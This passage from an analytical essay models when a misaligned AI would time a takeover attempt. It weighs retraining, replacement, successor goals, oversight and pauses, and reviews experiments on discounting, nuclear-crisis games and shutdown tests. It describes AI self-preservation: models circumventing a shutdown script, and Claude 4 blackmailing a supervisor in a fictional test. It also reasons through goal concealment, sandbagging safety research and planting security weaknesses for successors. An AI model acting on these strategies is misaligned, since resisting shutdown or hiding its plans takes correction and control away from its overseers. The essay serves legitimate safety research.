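The essay also considers the risk that developers abandon the AI for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a better model or a change in the company's management. The essay's guess is that this risk is lower than the risk from retraining but harder for the AI to avoid, so the AI would face some time pressure however it behaved.

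On this view, the first AI to attempt a takeover could be much weaker than people usually imagine. It might be worse than humans at many intellectual tasks but far better at others. It might also have faults that a stronger AI would have corrected, so defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might still stop it.

In the comments on the essay, one reader doubted that such a limited AI would judge the timing rationally, and thought some AIs would probably try to break out too early while others would wait too long. Another reader expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to be quite rational. If the first reader is right, attempts will be spread over a longer period than the stopping model predicts, and some will come from AIs with almost no chance of winning. Early failures would then be weak evidence of how patient the remaining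 AIs were.

### Whether a successor shares the agent's goals

Replacement by a newer model is a serious loss to an agent only if the newer model has different goals. Carlsmith imagines a model that its developers can contain and another, two generations later, that will be able to escape. Hiding its goals benefits the early model only if the later one is likely to share them or repay the favour. The early model could try to influence how developers train its successors, but it would need the ability and opportunity to do so undetected. The model in between would then have to do the same.

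A later model may share an earlier model's goals because developers often build successive models in similar ways from similar data. Carlsmith expects successive models to have values closer to each other's than to any given human's, though he allows that different training could make AIs' motives diverge a lot. He finds the possibility of similar values particularly worrying. An early model might leave a hidden weakness in security code for a later model to exploit, without needing to survive or to protect its own goals.

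Suppose an agent in the stopping model values a successor's victory at a fraction u of its own. It then loses only 1 − u of the prize when it is replaced, so a replacement hazard of h affects its timing like a total loss at the lower rate h(1 − u). With k = 0.1, r = 0.01 and h = 0.3, an agent that places no value on a successor's victory (u = 0) attacks after 2.8 years, with a 24% chance of winning. If u is 0.9, it waits 12.5 years or leaves the attack to a successor, and the chance of winning rises to 71%. Frequent replacement can therefore lead to early, failed attacks or to a plan that many generations of models carry forward, depending on how much each agent values its successors' victories.

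Models with different goals might also make a deal in which an early model helps a later one escape in return for a share of the power. This raises another commitment problem, because the later model may not exist yet and could keep all the power once free. Some analysts think AIs could solve this problem by predicting each other's reasoning very accurately. Carlsmith takes the idea seriously but doubts that it would be easy for AIs only somewhat more capable than humans.

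### How long models last

Recent practice suggests that AI models have short working lives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, about 22 months later.

If models lasted 22 months on average and were retired at random, the yearly hazard h would be about 0.55. With k = 0.1 and no concern for its successors, an agent would do best to attack after 1.7 years, when it would have a 15% chance of winning. One model is far too few to estimate an average, but a hazard near this level would make a plan lasting decades pointless unless later models shared the agent's goals.

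However, models aren't usually retired at random times. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date when it deprecates a model. A fixed date can concentrate the time pressure. Suppose an agent that had planned to wait 24 years learns it has only two left. If it has nothing to gain from peace, it should attack just before the deadline, with an 18% chance of winning at k = 0.1. If cooperating is worth 40% as much as victory, it should let the date pass without attacking. Operators should therefore limit the access of models that are close to retirement, or give them a reason not to mind being retired.

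Developers can also make retirement less final. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a blog post, praises the policy and says its author had seen nothing comparable at other AI labs. Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement and hopes to make old ones publicly available again.

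Anthropic has already made an exception for Opus 3, which paying subscribers can still use. But The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company has made no similar commitment for later models, because running costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Safety was one motive for the policy, since Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios where it faced replacement.

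A promise to keep a model's weights should reassure a patient agent that expects someone to run it again. But a stored model can't act, so if its goal is to change the world over the next thirty years, spending them in storage is almost as bad for it as deletion. The promise also doesn't protect goals that a model might lose during training, so it does little to reduce the time pressure from retraining.

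Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs, reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are significantly less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that damage them. If the newer models' aversion has weakened, they should be under less time pressure. But a model's answers about retirement are weak evidence of what it would do to avoid it, and newer models may just have learned to give calmer answers.

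### Rival AIs and better oversight

Rival AIs put pressure on an agent to act soon, because one of them might take control first. They also make a takeover less attractive, since the agent might have to share power with them. Carlsmith imagines a model at a less advanced company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. It could hide its goals until then and join in, but so many AIs with different values would be competing for power that it might get very little.

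Rivals can therefore make an agent attack sooner, if one of them is likely to win first, or give up on attacking, if the agent's own share of control would be too small. Suppose cooperating with humans is worth 10% as much to the agent as complete control. If the agent expected to win alone, attacking would be worthwhile only if its chance of winning were above 10%. If it would have to share control equally with three other AIs, victory would be worth a quarter as much, and the chance would have to be above 40%.

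Better oversight reduces the agent's chance of winning at any given time. Suppose improvements in oversight cut that chance by about 10% a year, with everything else as in the first example. An agent with r + h = 0.01 then attacks after 6.5 years, as it did when its goals were decaying at that rate, but its chance of winning is 25% instead of 48%. Improving oversight therefore gives the agent a motive for a preventive attack, but also makes that attack much less likely to succeed.

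Oversight can have the opposite effect if it slows the growth of AIs' power without reducing the power they already have. The agent then has less to gain from each year of waiting, but its position isn't getting worse. Carlsmith also points out that prisoners have less reason to plan an escape from a secure prison. Likewise, an AI that expects any attempt to fail may put its effort into something else.

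### Four threat models

The table compares four ways the contest over control could go. The percentages are from the first version of the stopping model, with k = 0.1 and nothing to gain from peace.

| Threat model | Time pressure | When it happens | Warning | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early weak attempt | Strong, because of retraining or replacement by models with different goals | Within months or a few years | Failed attempts are likely to come first | Low (25% at r + h = 0.3) |
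| Long concealment | Weak, because goals last or pass to successors | After decades, or sooner if AI advances quickly | Little, apart from signs of preparation | High (91% at r + h = 0.01) |
| Gradual lawful transfer | Mainly on people and companies | Over years or decades, with no decisive moment | Visible throughout, but easy to mistake for ordinary progress | The AI has no fight to win, and people may be unable to reverse the transfer |
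| No contest | Any level, if peace is always worth more than an attack | Never | None | No attempt |

An early, weak attack by an AI would give humans a useful warning, but it could also mislead them. The AIs that attacked would tend to be the ones under the most time pressure. If developers removed those and kept every model that had behaved well, they might be left with the AIs most willing to wait. To avoid this, developers would have to find out why an AI attacked and check whether the others had similar goals.

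An AI that conceals its plans for a long time may still act against humans in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks a schemer might do poor work on safety research or leave hidden weaknesses for later AIs to use. These acts already contest control, though less openly than a takeover does. They also give operators a chance to discover the plan, which is part of the hazard. An agent that prepares more aggressively will increase k but probably also h, so it may do better to prepare slowly.

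A gradual, lawful transfer of power to AI does not require any AI to have patient values, or even to want power. The essay *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment* relays an argument that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI. Machines would first replace human workers because they were cheaper or better. The companies that profited would then use their wealth to influence government and public opinion in favour of further replacement. Decision-makers who refused to reduce human involvement would lose their positions to others who agreed to do so.

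This scenario reverses the usual effect of time pressure. People hand over authority because they fear falling behind competitors, while an AI loses nothing by being slow. Defences against a sudden attack would do little to prevent this handover. Human patience might help more, since a company or government that could tolerate falling behind for a few years would be freer to keep people in charge.

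If an AI always values peace more than a conflict at the best odds it can expect, it won't start one. This could be true of an AI with modest goals, one that strongly objects to taking power, or, as in Barnett's argument, one among many of similar strength. The optimistic case depends on this outcome, but a long planning horizon alone doesn't produce it. In the early years, it would also be almost impossible to tell such an AI from one that was hiding its intentions for a long time.

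Which of the two hostile scenarios is more concerning depends heavily on whether goals carry over from one generation of models to the next. If they don't, developers replace models too quickly for a plan lasting decades to be plausible, so early, weak attempts are the greater concern. Replacing models quickly offers little protection if their successors keep the same goals. Developers could study this now by testing whether unwanted goals in one model reappear in its successors.

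### What a pause would change

During a pause in developing more capable AI, the agent's chance of winning would stay about the same, but discounting and the hazard would continue to reduce the value of a later victory. A long enough pause could therefore make it better for the agent to attack at once than to wait for progress to resume.

How long a pause must be to provoke an immediate attack depends on how close the agent is to its best moment to attack. With r + h = 0.01 and k = 0.1, an agent that has waited 20 of its planned 24 years has an 86% chance of winning and would attack if it expected the pause to last more than about a year. At year 10, with a 63% chance, it would attack only if it expected a pause of more than 22 years. An agent with r + h = 0.3 that has waited two of its planned 2.9 years would attack if it expected a pause of more than about ten weeks, although its chance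 of winning would be only 18%.

An early pause is much safer if the AI can gain something by cooperating. With m = 0.4, that last agent wouldn't attack at an 18% chance of winning, however long the pause was. It would need about six more years of progress before an attack was worthwhile, and a five-year pause at the same hazard would cut its chance of surviving long enough to attack from 17% to 4%.

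But the hazard might fall during a pause, because developers would also stop releasing the newer models that would have replaced the agent. If it fell to 0.05, the agent's chance of surviving to make the attempt would drop only from 17% to 13%. For a pause to remove dangerous agents, developers would have to keep testing, retraining or retiring the models they already had.

A pause achieves little against a very patient agent unless people use the time well. A five-year pause at r + h = 0.01 reduces the agent's chance of surviving to attack by about 5%. Better defences could do much more by keeping the agent's chance of winning permanently below the level at which it would attack. They would be easiest to introduce while AIs' chances were still poor, since an AI that already had good odds might attack before the defences were ready.

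If only one company paused, its AI might face even more time pressure, because rival AIs would continue to improve. A pause by every leading developer would avoid this problem, but it would also delay AI's benefits more. Bostrom's argument suggests that people who care about the very long run should accept the delay if it made a lasting disaster even slightly less likely. People who need a medical treatment that AI might discover in the next ten years have much more to lose by waiting.

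## What experiments with AI models show so far

The formulas above predict what an agent with a given discount factor would do. A proper test of these predictions would vary an AI model's patience and keep everything else the same, but none of the experiments below did this. Researchers instead asked models about delayed payments, varied how long a game was likely to last, added deadlines to simulated crises, and told models to stop in the middle of a task.

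### Choices about delayed money

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured the time preferences of language models. The researchers offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. From its choices, they estimated how much delayed money the model valued as highly as $1,000 now. For example, a model that valued $2,000 in two years as highly as $1,000 now gave money two years away half the weight of money today. This weight, called the discount factor, determines how much an agent loses by waiting, so the measurement bears on the premise that a patient agent loses little.

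The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't discount at a constant rate. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a payoff t months away has a weight of

1/(1 + kt)

where k measures how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 0.05, a payoff loses about 5% of its value if it moves from today to next month, but only about 1% if it moves from month 59 to month 60. People tend to discount in this way too. Among the models tested, the larger ones fitted the curve better.

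The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the discount curve doesn't establish this. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per month gives money five years away a weight of 0.25. An agent with a constant δ of 0.99 per month gives it about 0.55, and gives more weight than the first agent to money at any delay up to about 22 years.

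Hyperbolic discounting does affect conflict in another way, by making an agent change its mind. With k = 0.05, the agent would choose $1,040 in 60 months over $1,000 in 59 months, but after 59 months it would take the $1,000. Such an agent could sincerely agree to cooperate and then cheat when the temptation was close. It could also plan an attack and keep putting it off because the costs came first. The earlier formulas assume a constant δ, so they would not capture either behaviour.

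Choices about money are also a poor measure of how much a model cares about its own goals. A model can't spend $1,000, and its answers may just repeat what people usually say about money. Even a perfectly patient person should take money early if they can earn interest on it. The researchers left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve, so the results cover only models that answered as if they had stable time preferences.

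Two other tests in *Utility Engineering* are more relevant to control. One compared how much models liked various outcomes with how much power each outcome would give an AI. More capable models were generally more opposed to power gained by force, though a few capable ones were not. The other test found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

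A model with both attitudes might never attack anyone but still try to avoid retraining. The earlier calculations suggest that more patient models should dislike retraining more. It would be useful to know whether they did, but a correlation wouldn't settle the matter, because a model's size might affect both its patience and its attitude to retraining.

### Repeated games between models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example of a company and its agent. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the models knew which. This tests part of the premise about settlement, that expecting to meet again makes cooperation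 worthwhile.

With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

| Model | 90% chance of another round | 75% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

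As the theory predicts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. This put it at a disadvantage, because Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful strategies more copies in the next phase of the tournament and unsuccessful ones fewer. When the chance of another round was 25%, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

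Two models with the same incentives responded in opposite ways, probably because their developers had trained them differently. A longer future can make cooperation worthwhile, but a model may cooperate without that incentive or fail to respond to it.

The models also explained each choice and often mentioned how long the game might last, but their reasoning wasn't always good. In one match, Gemini wrote that a 25% chance of the game ending was a reason to maximise its points in the short term. Its opponent was a program that usually returns cooperation, and a 75% chance of another round is well above the 50% threshold, so Gemini would probably have earned more by cooperating.

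In another tournament, most of the players were language models, and the chance of another round was 90%. All three models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, cooperated at least 92% of the time. This is good news if AIs treat humans the same way. But Barnett expects rival AIs to help stop any one of them from taking over, and they would be less useful for this if they cooperated with each other so easily.

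Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now several generations old. They also told the models to maximise their total score, so a point in the tenth round was worth as much as one in the first. In effect, the experiment held δ at 1 and varied the hazard. Most of the experiments with people had the same limitation.

### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied time pressure by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models in a game announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

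Payne scored each action for how far it escalated the conflict. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, scored 125. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450, threatening a strategic nuclear attack scored 850, and full-scale nuclear war scored 1,000. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of the highest level it reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. It won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one, largely because it didn't predict that GPT-5.2 would become so aggressive.

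In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns, and its actions were often milder than its threats. Gemini recognised this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one, and it turned this campaign into full-scale nuclear war. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behaviour accurately, but that behaviour came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait.

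This result fits the earlier prediction that an agent attacks sooner when its opportunity is closing and it has little left to lose, but it is weak evidence that the deadlines were responsible. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Two of the deadline scenarios were about fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, which might make a leader more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne thinks deadlines are the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

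The games without deadlines also had time pressure. Some involved a rising power and a declining one, and the models were told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne found that models gave preventive reasons for acting in all of these games. But the instructions had practically supplied those reasons, so this is better evidence that the models can follow the logic of preventive war than that they would think of it themselves.

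Removing the deadline didn't reliably produce peace. When two copies of Claude played each other without a deadline, they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

The results are also discouraging about deterrence and settlement. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But the models had nothing of their own at stake when a fictional country was destroyed. The game also produced a winner and a loser, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one who liked taking risks. The models may have avoided compromise because it didn't fit their characters.

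### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Shutdown tests might show whether a model values its own future, so they are relevant to the premise that a patient agent has a lot to lose by fighting. In one test, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

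Instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2%.

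Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test with clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, the clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in all three models they tested, even when the researchers said that a more capable system would replace the model. An agent trying to protect its own future should have resisted replacement more strongly. The researchers also asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and the models always complied.

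The models most likely resisted because they were trying to finish the task and it was unclear which instruction mattered more. The high rates of resistance are therefore poor evidence that these models care about the distant future.

A model that resists shutdown whenever it has unfinished work can be dangerous even if it doesn't value its own survival. If its operators gave it a five-year project, it could have a reason to resist for five years, and it could arrive at that reason anew in every session. The danger is manageable as long as a clear instruction to allow shutdown always outweighs the task. It would be much greater if training gave a model a long-term goal of its own that such an instruction couldn't override.

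The model's behavior in a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In related tests, models sometimes used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only motive the scenario gave them.

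This is better evidence that a model may act as though it had something to lose from replacement. But the researchers didn't vary how much the model cared about the future, and they put the supervisor's secret where the model could hardly miss it. The 5 p.m. deadline also left the model little time to try anything else. The test would be more informative about patience if some models had an hour before the shutdown and others had a month.

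### Interrupting ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary situations. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request at a random point, and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models 63,000 times on three sets of recordings. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the right person.

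Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug fixes, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those on sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests in all three sets.

The rates were usually much higher when the models couldn't check who had sent the request. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. But ignoring an unverified request may be the right decision, so much of what looks like resistance may be reasonable doubt about who sent it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

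Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain every failure to comply. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Many models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished, while others carried on working without giving a reason. Telling the model that the task had been cancelled produced the least resistance on all three sets. This was also the only one of the six requests that didn't explicitly tell the model to stop, which again suggests that models were protecting the task more than themselves.

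When a model resists might show how patient it is. If it gets a payoff only when it finishes its task, an impatient model should resist mainly near the end, while a patient one should resist almost as much near the beginning. This is because a payoff 50 steps away keeps more than half its value at a discount factor of δ = 0.99 but almost none at δ = 0.9.

Biyani and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how far a model was into a recording and how often it failed to comply. On the bug fixes, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. On the command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because models became less suspicious of the requests. In the developer sessions, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. These figures don't distinguish patient models from impatient ones, because a model can't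 tell from its position in a recording how much work remains. Telling each model how many steps it had left would make this a much better test of patience.

The tests also cover only goals given in the models' instructions, and they begin only after someone has asked for a shutdown. A patient agent with a hidden goal might work to prevent anyone from asking, and it would still get a perfect score.

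### Long-running agents

An agent that works for days may do more harm than one that works for minutes, even if it is no more patient. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests, further training, better monitoring of whole runs, and more control for users.

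Longer runs give an agent more chances to do something unwanted, even if it cares about nothing beyond its next step, so seeing more unwanted behavior in them isn't evidence of patience. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of doing something unwanted at each step. It has about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and about a 63% chance in 10,000.

A persistent agent may also try an unauthorised method because the authorised one has failed, and a longer task gives it more obstacles. To show that it was acting for the long term, researchers would have to find it giving up progress on its current task to gain something useful afterwards, such as a copy of its weights or access the task didn't require. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its current task still needs monitoring, but a deadline or a clearer instruction might be enough to restrain it.

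### What a direct test of patience would need

Models can often recognise a test, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models judge how likely each recording was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95% for the bug fixes and 98% for the command-line tasks, but 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% for real use. The developer sessions, which are recordings of real work, are therefore much harder to tell from real use, although the models being tested may notice things that the judges don't.

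A low rate of resistance could mean that a model accepts human control or that it is waiting, because a patient agent may hide its plans. A high rate is more likely to come from confusion or impatience than from a long-term plan.

Small agents trained from scratch would avoid most of this problem, because researchers can choose the agents' discount factors and the agents would know nothing about tests. The agents could share the same world, rewards and risk of shutdown, and differ only in δ. Researchers could then give each agent a chance to disable its off switch, with a known probability of success and no reward after a failure. The earlier formula gives the lowest probability of success at which each agent should try. At a 1% hazard, for example, an agent with δ = 0.999 should sometimes try even if it will probably fail, while one with δ = 0.9 should try only if it will probably succeed.

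The simulated world would have to be simple enough for every agent to learn the best course of action. Otherwise, a patient agent might behave differently just because distant rewards are harder to learn from. Researchers could raise the reward for complying and see whether the patient agents stopped resisting. This would test whether trained agents follow these incentives, though it wouldn't show what goals a more advanced AI would have.

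Researchers can't set a language model's discount factor in the same way. But they could train copies of one model to make more or less patient choices in areas unrelated to shutdown, such as saving or planning a garden. After checking that the difference carried over to new choices, they would give every copy the same shutdown tests, with the same goals and stated risk of deletion. If the theory is right, the more patient copies should resist permanent deletion more strongly but object less to a temporary pause.
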